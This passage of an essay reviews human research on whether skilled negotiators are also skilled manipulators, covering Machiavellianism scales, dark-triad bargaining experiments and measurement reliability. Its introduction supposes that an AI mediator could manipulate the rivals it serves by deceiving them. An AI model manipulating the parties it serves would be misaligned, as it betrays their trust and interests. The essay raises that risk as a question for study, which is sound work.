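# Whether good negotiators are also good manipulators: the human evidence and what it suggests about AI

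## What the question asks and how the two skills are measured

Negotiation is a process in which two or more parties who want different things look for an agreement that leaves each of them better off than no agreement would. Treaties and company mergers are well-known examples, but people also negotiate over salaries, holiday plans and whether a child finishes the vegetables, as Boothby, Cooney and Schweitzer note in their research review *Embracing Complexity* (2023). In mediation, a third person helps the parties negotiate by bringing them together, carrying messages between them and suggesting terms, usually without any power to impose those terms. Some mediators also use rewards, threats or pressure. Political scientists often call this directive approach "manipulative" mediation, but it need not involve deception. For example, a mediator might openly offer aid to whichever side signs.

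Manipulation here means changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses. Manipulation skill is the ability to do that, and the best evidence of it is performance, such as getting a target to believe a lie or sign a bad contract. A disposition to manipulate is a tendency to do it, whether well or badly. Someone can be both willing and able to manipulate and still not profit from it. In everyday talk, "she's a ruthless negotiator" may mean that she is willing to lie, that she lies well, or that she profits from lying.

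Whether good negotiators are also good manipulators is an old question about people, but it now has practical importance because companies or governments may want AI systems to help rivals reach agreements, for instance by finding trades that neither side had noticed. To do this well, a system has to work out what each party wants, fears and would accept, and then choose words that persuade them. Manipulation seems to require much the same abilities. If negotiation skill and manipulation skill are tightly coupled in people, meaning that they rise and fall together, that is some reason to expect that a good AI mediator would also be able to manipulate the rivals it serves. If people often have one skill without the other, there is less reason to worry, but some concern remains because AI systems don't acquire their abilities the way people do.

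### Scoring a negotiation

"Good negotiator" has several meanings, which an example with invented numbers can help distinguish. Ana and Ben are closing a business they own together and have to divide the client list and the equipment. Ana wants to keep trading, so the client list is worth 80 points to her and the equipment 20. Ben wants to open a workshop, so the client list is worth 20 points to him and the equipment 80. They can divide either one in any proportion.

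| Deal | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split both issues evenly | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Ana takes the clients, Ben the equipment | 80 | 80 | 160 |
| Ana takes the clients and a quarter of the equipment | 85 | 60 | 145 |
| Ana takes everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The even split looks fair but wastes 60 points. The move from the first row to the second is what negotiation researchers call value creation, which means finding terms that raise the total worth of the deal to all parties. The method here is logrolling, or giving way on what matters less to you in return for what matters more. It needs at least two issues on which the parties' priorities differ, and De Dreu (2014) lists the potential for such trades in multi-issue negotiations among the main lessons of the field. Value claiming is getting a larger share of what the deal is worth, which the research group Ethical Systems describes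 as going for the biggest piece of the pie.

If Ana receives a fraction *x* of the clients and *y* of the equipment, she scores 80*x* + 20*y*, Ben scores 20(1 − *x*) + 80(1 − *y*), and the total is 100 + 60(*x* − *y*). So the total is highest when Ana has all of the clients and none of the equipment. From there, Ben loses four points for each point Ana gains.

Now suppose Ana lies and tells Ben that the equipment matters to her as much as the clients do. She then offers him three quarters of it, as if this were a concession, in exchange for the whole client list. As the third row shows, she gets 5 points more than in the honest trade and Ben gets 20 fewer, though he is still 10 points ahead of an even split and may be pleased with the deal. Lying makes Ana a better negotiator if we measure value claimed (85 against 80), but not if we measure value created (145 against 160). If Ben also tells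 this lie, neither sees any reason to trade, and they are likely to end up back at 50 each.

Ben's satisfaction is itself an outcome of the negotiation. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, defined subjective value as the social and emotional consequences of a negotiation, meaning how satisfied, respected and trusting a party feels afterwards. They asked 103 students, members of the public and negotiation practitioners what they had cared about in their own past negotiations, and coded the answers into 20 categories. Negotiation theorists then sorted the categories, which fell into four groups: feelings about the outcome, about oneself, about the process and about the relationship. The team built a questionnaire from these groups, and its scores predicted whether people were willing to deal with the same counterpart again.

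Curhan and colleagues cite experiments in which negotiators who concentrated on their aspirations got better deals but were less happy with them. They also observe that outside a classroom, people rarely learn the best terms the other side would have accepted, so a feeling of success is often the only feedback they get. Someone who has been skillfully manipulated may report high subjective value because the manipulation worked, so a counterpart's satisfaction doesn't prove that the negotiator was honest. Still, in *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010), people who felt better after a first round of negotiation did better in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round points.

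Nearly all such scores come from laboratory exercises. Researchers give each participant a sheet of point values, so they can compute how much value the pair left unclaimed. But Boothby and colleagues warn that the field relies heavily on simplified simulations among strangers, and that a tactic that works on a stranger can fail on a friend. A person who scores well in these exercises is good at one-off deals with unfamiliar people, and extending that finding to diplomats or long-standing business partners requires further argument.

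### The Mach-IV and what its items ask

Psychologists have mostly studied manipulation through personality questionnaires, especially ones that measure Machiavellianism, a trait marked by cynicism and willingness to manipulate. Richard Christie and Florence Geis set out the standard measure, the Mach-IV, in *Studies in Machiavellianism* (1970). Dahling, Whitaker and Levy (2009) recount in *The Development and Validation of a New Machiavellianism Scale* that Christie and Geis began with how the leaders of political and religious extremist groups manipulated their followers. They collected statements from Niccolò Machiavelli's *The Prince* and *The Discourses*, added similar ones, and cut the list to 20 over several versions. Researchers call a high scorer a "high Mach".

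The statements fall into three types: interpersonal tactics, cynical views of human nature, and abstract morality. McGraw Hill's *Activity 10.6 Machiavellianism Scale*, a textbook exercise, reprints all twenty. One of the tactical statements is "It is wise to flatter important people", and one of the cynical ones is that anybody who trusts another person completely is asking for trouble. Other statements are scored in reverse, so agreeing that honesty is always the best policy lowers the score. A few are odd, such as one about whether people with incurable diseases should be able to choose a painless death, which has no obvious bearing on manipulation.

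Dahling and colleagues also report that the scale is shakier than its popularity suggests. One way to check a questionnaire is to score its two halves separately and see whether they agree, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. An early study put this figure at 0.73 for men and only 0.39 for women, and later American samples came in at 0.59 and 0.52. Noise of this kind hides real relationships. An observed correlation shrinks by roughly the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, so with a reliability of 0.52, a true correlation of 0.30 between Machiavellianism and negotiation results would show up as about 0.22, even if the researchers measured the results perfectly. A weak or missing correlation in a small study using the Mach-IV is therefore poor evidence that nothing is there. (The figures are not always this bad: the scale did noticeably better, at 0.74 on a related index, in the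 2002 student sample described below.)

Later scales changed the content as well as the wording. Christie and Geis wrote a successor, the Mach-V, which forced respondents to choose between statements so that it was harder to pick answers just because they looked respectable. Its reliability was low, and researchers largely abandoned it. The scale that Dahling and colleagues built treats Machiavellianism as a propensity to distrust others, manipulate amorally, seek control and seek status. The Short Dark Triad (SD3), a brief questionnaire covering three traits, puts more weight on patience and alliances. In the list *Modified order of the SD3 items*, the Machiavellian statements include getting important people on your side and avoiding open conflict with those who may be useful later. Someone could agree with both without being especially cynical or dishonest.

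### The dark triad and the dispute over it

The "three traits at once" are Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Paulhus and Williams (2002) gave the group its name in *The Dark Triad of personality*. Narcissism here means grandiosity, entitlement and a sense of superiority, and psychopathy means impulsiveness and thrill-seeking with little empathy or anxiety. All three traits vary by degree in the general population, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

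Researchers disagree about whether these are really three traits. Paulhus and Williams gave standard questionnaires to 245 students and found that the traits correlated with one another at between 0.25 and 0.50, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one. Of the five broad dimensions that psychologists commonly use to describe personality, only low agreeableness went with all three traits. Paulhus and Williams concluded that the traits overlap but are distinct. A review of work behaviour, *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behaviors*, reached the same conclusion. But *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature*, which also pooled many earlier studies, found substantial overlap, questioned whether the traits are distinct enough to deserve separate names, and criticised the usual measures as too simple. The sharpest challenge comes from *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism*, which reported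 that, in a sample of 393 people, a statistical model merging those two traits fitted the answers as well as one keeping all three apart.

An equal fit suggests that the questionnaires don't distinguish cunning from impulsiveness well, though it doesn't prove that the two are the same. That is nearly as much of a problem for the study of negotiation. In theory, a Machiavellian plans and waits for the right moment. Yet in Paulhus and Williams's sample, Machiavellianism went with *low* conscientiousness (a correlation of −0.34), which is not what one would expect of a patient schemer. So if people who score high on Machiavellianism do badly in a bargaining experiment, the reason might be that manipulation fails, or that the scale has picked out some careless and impatient people. Paulhus and Jones, in *Measures of Dark Personalities*, describe the three traits as conceptually distinct but empirically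 overlapping, with callousness in common. That seems about right, and it means that findings about "Machiavellians" are often partly findings about callous people in general.

### Attitude is not ability

Respondents to these questionnaires report what they believe, approve of and like doing, so none of the questionnaires measures whether they can manipulate anyone. For example, a person can agree with the Short Dark Triad statement about liking to use "clever manipulation" to get their way and still be very bad at it. Someone who looks down on flattery may also be very good at it when they need to be.

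The best manipulators may not score high on the Mach-IV, because it depends on people admitting to views that most people would dislike. A skilled deceiver with a reason to seem honest, such as a job applicant, can pick the answers an honest person would give. Anonymous research with nothing at stake reduces this problem, but even there a high Mach is, strictly, a person who *says* they hold Machiavellian views.

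The sparse evidence on ability gives no reason to treat Machiavellianism as a measure of manipulation skill. Among Paulhus and Williams's students, Machiavellianism was almost unrelated to intelligence test scores (a correlation of 0.04). Students with higher Machiavellianism scores did somewhat worse on the verbal part of the test relative to the non-verbal part, which the two researchers thought hard to reconcile with the stereotype of the smooth-talking manipulator. The ability to read and handle people would be a more relevant comparison than general intelligence, but *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a later meta-analysis, found almost no evidence on whether that ability is related to Machiavellianism. To measure manipulation skill directly, researchers have to watch people manipulate others, for example by having them lie to observers and counting how many observers are fooled.

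### Three readings of the question

With these measures in hand, "are good negotiators also good manipulators?" turns into three questions, each calling for different evidence.

- **Do manipulative people negotiate better?** This is about disposition. It would take a finding that high scorers on the Mach-IV or a similar scale get better results than low scorers across many counterparts, and the answer could differ by measure. High Machs might claim more value, create less, and leave their counterparts resentful.
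- **Are skilled negotiators skilled manipulators?** This is about coupling, and a personality questionnaire cannot settle it. The same people would have to take two performance tests, one of negotiating and one of deceiving or exploiting others, and those who did well on one would have to do well on the other.
- **Do the same abilities serve both?** Here the evidence would be some separately measured ability, such as reading other people's emotions, that predicts success at both tasks. It would be stronger still if the link between the two skills shrank once researchers took that ability into account.

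A yes to one of these questions does not imply a yes to the others. Suppose reading people well helps with both honest trades and lies, but most people who are good at it prefer honest trades. Then the two skills share an underlying ability, and skilled negotiators could manipulate if they chose to, but a study of people high in Machiavellianism ("high Machs") might find that they have no advantage in negotiations. The reverse is also possible. High Machs might win larger shares just by making greedy demands and not minding the other side's anger, without being especially good at deception.

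If a negotiation exercise rewards the share of points claimed, and nothing stops participants from lying about their priorities, it partly tests manipulation, so some correlation between negotiation and manipulation skill is built in. Ana's 85 points are an example. Joint value is a better measure in this respect because her lie lowered it.

All three questions also assume that negotiation skill is a trait of the person and not mostly an accident of the deal. Ana's result depended on Ben believing her. If she had faced someone more suspicious, she might have ended up with 50, and a researcher who saw only one of those deals would have learned little about her.

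## Whether some people are reliably better negotiators

Researchers would have to watch Ana bargain with several other people to find out whether she is skilled or was just lucky to face Ben. This matters for the comparison with manipulation because two skills can be correlated across people only if each is fairly stable in each person.

For decades, most researchers thought that differences between people hardly mattered in bargaining. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, trace this "irrelevance consensus" to an early narrative review based on limited data. Individual studies also looked discouraging. Barry and Friedman (1998), in *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation*, mention 16 early experiments on authoritarian attitudes and bargaining, of which nine found a link and seven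 found none. But studies like these tested whether a single trait predicted results, so finding no link could mean either that there was no stable skill to predict or that the researchers had picked the wrong trait.

### Bargaining with everyone in the group

A round-robin design avoids this problem because researchers look for consistency in the results themselves. For *Are some negotiators better than others?* (2008), the negotiation researcher Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues surveyed nearly 150 MBA students and divided them into groups of four or five. Each student negotiated with everyone else in the group, with a different exercise for each partner, such as a company merger or a car purchase. The researchers scored how much value each person claimed and created. Harvard's Program on Negotiation reports in *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences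 Matter?* that consistent differences between individuals accounted for 46% of the variation in scores.

The usual way to analyse such data is the Social Relations Model, which treats Ana's score against Ben as a sum:

score = *m* + *a* + *p* + *e*

Here *m* is the average score, *a* is how much better or worse than average Ana does with partners in general, *p* is how much better or worse than average people do against Ben, and *e* is whatever remains. Researchers can't separate these from a single deal, but with a full round robin they can see whether Ana does well against everyone or everyone does well against Ben.

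A share of 46% is large for personality research, where a trait that correlates with an outcome at 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation. It also suggests that the older studies were right to look for reliable differences between negotiators but used the wrong measures.

The traits behind this consistency were harder to find. *Conflict Management and Negotiation*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, reports that highly intelligent students in the 2008 study created more value than others but claimed slightly less of it, so intelligence made no significant difference to their overall performance. Creative students were good at finding trades between issues, but their total scores were no better than average. *Individual Differences in Negotiation*, a later review in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, concludes that the most reliable predictors are positive expectations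 and comfort with negotiating. The review presents this as good news because people can change their expectations. But some of the correlation may exist because people who have already done well have reason to feel confident.

### The person and the pairing

The leftover term *e* in a round robin combines luck with effects specific to the pairing. For example, Ana might do badly against Ben in particular because his bluster unsettles her. The direct way to separate luck from pairing effects would be to have Ana and Ben negotiate the same deal again, but by then they would know each other's priorities and tactics.

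Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues (2018), in *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, solved this with twins. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a twin. While Ana bargains with Ben, their twins bargain with each other elsewhere, and both sets of twins then move on to other counterparts in the same order. If Ana and her twin both struggle against Ben and his twin, but not against other people, the pairing is the likely cause. The pairing explained more of the variation in economic results than the individuals did. For subjective value, individual differences explained more than twice as much as the pairing.

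This weakens the case for a general skill at winning points but doesn't rule it out. The twins bargained over a fixed sum, where one side's gain is the other's loss, whereas the MBA students could also find trades that benefited both sides. People may differ more consistently in finding such trades than in haggling. Twins are also imperfect substitutes for each other, so the method probably misses part of each person's effect on the outcome and part of each pair's.

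Negotiators' behaviour seems to be more consistent than their results. In *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners* (Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, 2023), people in groups of four took turns negotiating with one another while the researchers coded a wide range of behaviours. Negotiators behaved much the same way from one partner to the next. They also drew moderately consistent behaviour from their partners, and the two people in a pair tended to behave alike. A consistent style may still be unsuccessful, since someone can make the same mistake with every partner.

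*Practices of Effective Negotiators*, a summary of another paper by Elfenbein and colleagues for people who work in conflict resolution, says that better negotiators share and seek more information, make more offers, and accurately understand the other side's interests, an ability a manipulator would also want.

### Haggling over a price and solving a problem

Barry and Friedman provide the fullest evidence on particular traits. They ran one experiment on pure haggling and another on a negotiation with room for joint gains. The participants in both were graduate management students who had rated themselves several weeks earlier on 100 adjectives covering the five broad dimensions of personality. The researchers measured cognitive ability by scores on the GMAT, the business-school admission test.

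In the first experiment, 184 pairs haggled over the unit price of an industrial commodity. The seller would accept no less than $10 and the buyer would pay no more than $35. The second experiment had 49 pairs. One person represented the developer of a new shopping mall, and the other represented a large store that was to rent space there. They had to write a contract clause on how freely the store could use or sublet its space. They had no menu of options with point values, so they had to invent terms. Two trained coders judged the 43 agreements they reached. The table gives the correlations, which for the mall exercise are between the pair's combined trait scores and the total value of the deal.

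| Trait | Buyer's gain (price) | Seller's gain (price) | Joint value (mall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.26 | −0.11 | 0.00 |
| Agreeableness | −0.07 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.03 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| Cognitive ability | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

Extraverts did worse at haggling, apparently because they were more prone to anchoring. When the other side opened with an extreme price, they made counteroffers closer to it. Once the researchers controlled for the midpoint of the opening offers, extraversion no longer predicted gains. The average price was about $18 in the 21 pairs with a markedly extraverted seller and a markedly introverted buyer, compared with about $23 in the 13 pairs with the roles reversed. The difference of about $5 was a fifth of the $25 bargaining range.

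Barry and Friedman also call agreeableness a liability in haggling, but the evidence for this is weaker. Agreeableness had almost no overall relationship with either side's gains. It hurt sellers who had set themselves low targets, but had little effect on those with high targets. This matters for manipulation because low agreeableness is the one broad dimension that all three dark-triad traits share. If being disagreeable brings so little advantage in a one-issue price haggle, where toughness ought to help most, there is no strong reason to expect people who score high on those traits to be naturally better negotiators.

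Cognitive ability mattered only when the negotiation involved a problem to solve. It correlated at 0.40 with joint value and at 0.50 with the coders' ratings of how well a deal bridged both sides' interests, although only 38 pairs had the necessary data. The developer's test score correlated at 0.50 with the *store's* gain and at −0.26 with the developer's own, so the developer didn't benefit from being cleverer, though the second figure was too uncertain to rule out zero.

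The missing effect of conscientiousness is odd, since nearly every negotiation textbook recommends preparation. Barry and Friedman suspected that their haggling exercise was the reason, because it gave participants their objectives and walk-away prices and left them little to prepare. *From Preparation to Performance* (2025) supports this explanation. It loosened the constraints that most experiments place on bargaining and found that conscientious people planned more and got better individual results.

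### What pooling the studies adds

Sharma and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis of the available studies and rejected the consensus that individual differences are irrelevant to negotiation. Cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits each predicted at least one negotiation outcome. Of the Big Five personality traits, only conscientiousness predicted none.

Later authors have drawn different lessons from this work. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016) cite it as evidence that personality matters in negotiation, as it does in job performance, and repeat its call to recognise the "potentially far-reaching role" of individual differences. But Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, describes the empirical results as "relatively weak", even though she was one of the three researchers who did the meta-analysis.

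The two readings are compatible, because one is about whether the effects exist and the other is about how big they are. A meta-analysis can pool enough participants to show that a correlation of 0.10 is not zero, but that correlation accounts for only 1% of the variation. Predicting "at least one" outcome is also easier than it sounds. Sharma and colleagues looked at individual economic value, joint economic value, and the subjective value of both the negotiator and the counterpart, so each trait had at least four chances. Wilson and colleagues were arguing against the view that traits have no effect, while Elfenbein wanted to explain why the effect is smaller than most people expect. She argues that much of a trait's effect depends on the other person, because negotiators choose whom to deal with, form expectations of each other, and react differently to the same behaviour.

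The meta-analysis also found stronger effects in field data than in the laboratory. That fits the conscientiousness explanation, since people outside the laboratory have to prepare for themselves. It may also be because students on a selective course, who take part in experiments, are similar in intelligence, and a trait that barely varies can't predict much. But real negotiations are rarely scored in points, and where a field study relies on ratings by managers or colleagues, their general opinion of a person could inflate the link between traits and performance.

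### Reading the other side's emotions

Emotional intelligence is the ability to recognise, understand, use and manage emotions. In *Sense and sensibility*, Schlegel, Mehu and colleagues (2017) tested whether it helps negotiators more than general reasoning does. They recruited 130 people in Switzerland, mostly students, and put them in same-sex pairs to negotiate a job contract with eight issues, including salary and vacation days. One person played the recruiter and the other the employee, and both were paid according to the points they earned. Before negotiating, participants watched 83 short clips of actors and chose which of 14 emotions each actor was expressing.

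Recruiters who scored higher on the emotion test reached deals with higher joint gains, but the extra value went to the employees they negotiated with. When a recruiter scored one standard deviation higher, the employee's points were on average about 0.42 standard deviations higher, while the recruiter's own points barely changed (−0.03). General reasoning ability predicted neither joint nor individual gains, and none of the Big Five personality traits correlated with the results.

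These findings are fairly fragile. The employee's emotion recognition did not predict joint gains, and across all participants the simple correlations between emotion recognition and points were only about 0.1. The team also tested several abilities against several outcomes for each role, which makes it more likely that some result would be significant by chance.

Still, the pattern resembles what Barry and Friedman found for the developer's intelligence, and what the 2008 round robin found for intelligent students, who created more value and claimed slightly less. In all three, abilities that people might be expected to use to exploit a counterpart mostly enlarged the deal or benefited the other side. But student volunteers with a small sum at stake had little reason to exploit anyone. Schlegel and colleagues point to a 2007 study in which negotiators who were better at recognizing emotions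 gained slightly more for themselves. They suggest that its participants, business students in a management class, may have cared more about their own results, perhaps because their reputations were involved. If so, the same ability can benefit either party, depending on what the negotiator wants.

### How unreliable measurement hides a link

Many of the weak and missing correlations above come from studies in which each person negotiated once. The earlier calculation for the Mach-IV assumed that researchers had measured negotiation results perfectly. They never do, and errors in both measures shrink a correlation:

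observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

A true correlation of 0.30 between a trait and negotiation skill would be observed as about 0.18 if the questionnaire had a reliability of 0.75 and a single negotiation had a reliability of 0.50 (0.30 × √(0.75 × 0.50) ≈ 0.18).

A reliability of 0.50 for one negotiation is not especially pessimistic. If the whole 46% in the round-robin study were due to the person scoring the points, the reliability of a single result would be about 0.46, and the twin study implies that it could be lower in pure haggling. Researchers sometimes report higher reliabilities that measure something else. The combined ratings of Barry and Friedman's two coders had reliabilities between 0.74 and 0.81, but this means only that the coders agreed about the deal in front of them, not that the same negotiators would have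 done as well with someone else. Smolinski (2023), in *In Search of Master Negotiators*, sees strong evidence for stable differences in performance but no general consensus on how to evaluate it, at least in classrooms and competitions.

Detecting a small correlation takes a large sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation *r* at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly (2.8/*r*)² + 3 people. That is about 90 people for a correlation of 0.30 and about 240 for 0.18. A study with 40 independent observations would detect a correlation of 0.18 only about one time in five. So a series of small studies could easily produce the mixture of positive and null results that convinced an earlier generation that individual differences were irrelevant. Some null results may still be correct, though, because the true correlation may be zero.

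Scores are much more reliable when each person negotiates several times. If the score from one negotiation has a reliability of 0.50, the average of four has a reliability of about 0.80. In the example, this raises the observed correlation to 0.23, and the study needs about 150 people instead of 240.

The problem is worse when comparing negotiation skill directly with manipulation skill, because both have to be measured from performance. If one negotiation and one deception test each had a reliability of 0.50, a true correlation of 0.30 between the skills would appear as 0.15, and a study would need about 350 people to detect it.

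## Machiavellian and other dark traits in bargaining experiments

Christie and Geis, who created the Mach-IV, also tested whether high scorers win more when they bargain. In their 1970 book, the gap between high and low scorers looked much larger than any that later researchers found for traits such as extraversion.

### The Ten Dollar Game

In their best-known experiment, three people sat at a table with ten one-dollar bills on it. One had scored high on Machiavellianism, one near the middle and one low. The money went to whichever two agreed on how to divide it, and the third got nothing. Players could make offers, try to persuade each other, and drop a tentative deal for a better one.

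High scorers won $5.57 on average, middle scorers $3.14 and low scorers $1.29. An equal share would have been $3.33.

Whatever the division of the money in this game, some pair of players can do better by making a different deal. Suppose the low and middle scorers agree to take $5 each. The high scorer, who would get nothing, can offer the middle scorer $6 and keep $4, which leaves both better off. The low scorer can then outbid that offer, and so on. For a division to withstand every counter-offer, each of the three pairs would already have to hold the full $10 between them. Those three amounts would add up to $30, but the sum counts each player's money twice, so it can only come to $20.

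Logic alone therefore can't determine who wins, and a lot depends on who proposes a deal first, who makes a partner feel secure, and who is willing to abandon a partner. Making a partner feel secure may take skill at handling people, but abandoning one mostly takes willingness. A player who treats a tentative agreement as binding will lose money to one who doesn't, even if the other player is a clumsy liar. The game also measures only value claiming, because the total is $10 whatever the players do.

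If seven groups played, for 21 people in all, the averages correspond to whole-dollar totals of $39, $22 and $9. If three of the seven high scorers had each won nothing instead of $6, the high scorers' average would have been $3.00, slightly less than an equal share.

At least one later experiment with groups of three found no difference between high and low Machs. In *The effects of Machiavellianism and locus of control on bargaining behavior*, a Texas Christian University dissertation, 45 high Machs and 45 low Machs formed alliances and divided money. Machiavellianism did not affect whom they wanted as allies, which alliances they formed or how they split the money. But the high Machs in this sample also believed that outside forces control what happens to them, while the low Machs believed that they controlled it themselves. People who think luck will decide may not bargain very hard,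 which could have cancelled out an advantage from Machiavellianism.

Results in three-person games also depend on how well the players understand the rules. *Machiavellianism and Power-Dependence Relations in Same and Mixed-Sex Triads* (Benedict, 1972) describes a 1960 experiment in which Kelley and Arrowood gave the players weights of 4, 3 and 2. Any two players could win by joining forces, so all three had equal power. Yet 85% of participants believed at some point that the player with the 4 was the strongest, and only 25% still believed it at the end. The other two players shut out the player with the 4 in 47% of groups, against 33% expected by chance. In a game like this, someone can win just by understanding the rules sooner than the others.

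### When high Machs have an advantage

Christie and Geis reviewed 50 experiments on bargaining and attitude change to see when high Machs did better than low Machs. They concluded that three conditions favour high Machs: face-to-face contact, room to improvise what to say and when to say it, and "irrelevant affect", meaning emotional involvement with people or issues that has no bearing on winning. The Ten Dollar Game meets all three conditions, since the players sit together, have no script, and in many cases find it unpleasant to shut someone out.

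The proposed explanation is mainly about concentration. Low Machs get caught up in the conversation and in their feelings about it, while high Machs keep thinking about how to win. Christie and Geis called this detachment the "cool syndrome". In this account, high Machs may win because their opponents are distracted rather than because they deceive well.

A study of online poker players offers some evidence against the idea that high Machs are especially cool. In *Machiavelli as a poker mate*, Palomaki et al. (2016) found that high Machs bluffed no more often than others but made bigger bluffs, and were more upset when an opponent trapped them. However, a player can be annoyed about losing money and still think clearly, and online poker lacks the face-to-face contact that the theory requires.

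Hazleton (1977), in *Machiavellianism, Power, and Communication Behavior in the Creative Alternative Game*, gives Christie and Geis's count of how often high and low Machs differed:

| Conditions present | Studies | Studies with a difference |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 13 | 13 |
| Two | 12 | 7 |
| One | 13 | 5 |
| None | 11 | 0 |

(The studies add up to 49 and not 50, so one of the figures must be slightly off.)

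Christie and Geis identified these conditions by analysing the same studies, so the striking pattern in the table partly reflects how well they fitted an explanation to results they already had. They also counted a study as a success if high Machs "won more, were persuaded less, persuaded others more, or behaved as predicted", so the 13 successes in the top row cannot all be counted as bargaining victories.

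The perfect record in the top row is a reason for caution. Suppose high Machs have an advantage under all three conditions, and each study had an 80% chance of detecting it. All 13 studies would then detect it only about one time in 18 (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055), and most psychology experiments of that period probably had a lower than 80% chance. Either the advantage was very large, or generous counting or unpublished failures inflated the record.

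Studies that came after the book test the theory more fairly because their results could not have shaped it. Hazleton cites two that support the theory. Burgoon (1971) looked at a loosely structured communication course and a highly structured public-speaking course, and found no significant link between Machiavellianism and success in the structured one. Young and Hurt (1973) tried to change people's attitudes through a live speaker, an audio tape or a written text. High Machs changed their minds less than low Machs when the speaker was live, but the two groups didn't differ with the tape or the text. Neither study involved bargaining.

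### Bargaining in and out of sight

Fry (1985), in *The effect of dyad Machiavellianism and visual access on integrative bargaining outcomes*, had pairs bargain over a deal with room for joint gains, some in view of each other and some not. Barry and Friedman cite the study as showing that high Machs got better results than low Machs. But they also cite Greenhalgh and Neslin (1983), who found the opposite, and they treat this conflict as typical of research on personality and bargaining, in which few findings had proved replicable.

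*The dark side of negotiation* (Woodworth, Black and colleagues, 2016) reports a more recent experiment in which 206 students negotiated over a pair of concert tickets for 20 minutes. The researchers randomly assigned the students to negotiate in person or by computer chat, and each student played a buyer or a seller trying to get as much money as possible (UBC Okanagan News, *Manipulators less convincing online than in person, UBC research shows*, 2016). The negotiation was purely competitive, so there was no value to create.

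Students with higher dark-triad scores did better face to face than online, where they were 12.5% less successful than students with lower scores. Woodworth concluded that the qualities that let such people charm, intimidate or exploit others "appear to require a live, in-person audience".

These are essentially the same finding. The students were haggling over a fixed sum, so if nearly every pair reached a deal, high scorers could do worse online than in person only if low scorers did better online. The findings also don't establish that high scorers beat low scorers face to face, because high scorers could have been about average in person and below average online.

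Charm is only one explanation of the difference. Chat gives people more time to think before they answer, which might help a counterpart resist pressure or make an impatient negotiator careless. The reported measure was negotiation success, so it doesn't show how often high scorers lied or whether their partners believed them. The results also concern the dark triad as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy was responsible.

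Even so, face-to-face contact is the best supported of Christie and Geis's three conditions. Young and Hurt found the same pattern for persuasion, and about 40 years later Woodworth and colleagues found it for haggling, using broader trait measures and a different task.

### A larger share of a smaller deal

Leanne ten Brinke and colleagues (2015) used an exercise that could show whether dark traits hurt value creation, which the Ten Dollar Game and the ticket sale could not. The Program on Negotiation's *Negotiating with Difficult Personalities and “Dark” Personality Traits* describes how they paired undergraduate business students to negotiate the sale of a family business, with room both to claim value and to create it. The students filled in dark triad questionnaires two months later, as part of a class assignment, so the questions couldn't have influenced how they bargained.

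Students who scored high on psychopathy claimed more value than the others but were significantly less effective at creating it. The two effects largely cancelled out, so their overall results were about the same as everyone else's. Students who scored high on Machiavellianism or narcissism did not claim more value.

On the scale of the earlier example with Ana and Ben, a negotiator who takes half of a deal worth 160 points gets 80. One who takes 55% of a deal worth 145 also gets about 80, but leaves the other side with about 65 instead of 80. So a ruthless negotiator may gain nothing while the other side loses. The two negotiators would seem equally good if judged by their own points, but the ruthless one would seem better if judged by share of the deal.

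The evidence that psychopathy reduces a pair's joint results is weaker. If it does, pairs in which both negotiators scored high on psychopathy should do especially badly. Those pairs did get slightly worse joint results, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Psychopathy and Machiavellianism may have similar effects on bargaining even when only the result for psychopathy is statistically significant. With 100 people, for example, a correlation of 0.25 between psychopathy and value claimed would be significant and a correlation of 0.10 for Machiavellianism would not, but the difference between the two could be due to chance. The common questionnaires also don't separate the traits well, and an unreliable scale can make a real link harder to detect.

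*Individual Difference Effects on Negotiation Strategies and Outcomes* suggests that Machiavellianism also inclines people towards claiming. Pairs of students negotiated a job offer, one as the candidate and the other as the manager. Those who scored higher on Machiavellianism used more emotional tactics and more "distributive" ones, which are meant to win a larger share. But higher gains, for individuals and for pairs, went with "integrative" tactics, which involve looking for terms that suit both sides. People high in Machiavellianism may therefore favour tactics that don't serve them very well when cooperation could bring gains.

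### Narcissism

Findings on narcissism conflict. In *Narcissism and Negotiation*, Park, Ferrero and colleagues (2013) had 70 MBA students complete a negotiation exercise, then rate their own and their counterparts' emotions and how much they liked and trusted their counterparts. Narcissism was associated with better economic results but worse relations between the negotiators.

Kong (2015), in *Narcissists' negative perception of their counterpart's competence and benevolence*, paired undergraduates and found no economic advantage for narcissists. According to the Program on Negotiation's summary, narcissistic students thought their counterparts less competent and less benevolent, and trusted them less, but their counterparts tended to see the narcissists as more benevolent and trustworthy than other people.

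In Kong's study, then, any damage to the relationship was mostly on the narcissist's side. Seeming kind to a partner while privately looking down on them gives a false impression, which could be a sign of manipulation skill. But the false impression may not be deliberate, since narcissistic people may simply be pleasant company for half an hour. If they were using their charm to exploit anyone, it didn't get them better deals.

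Of the three studies that looked at narcissism separately, only Park and colleagues found that it helped negotiators. Their participants were MBA students, while Kong and ten Brinke used undergraduates, so experience may have made a difference. But three studies are too few to separate the effect of experience from differences in the exercises or from chance.

### Games with one decision

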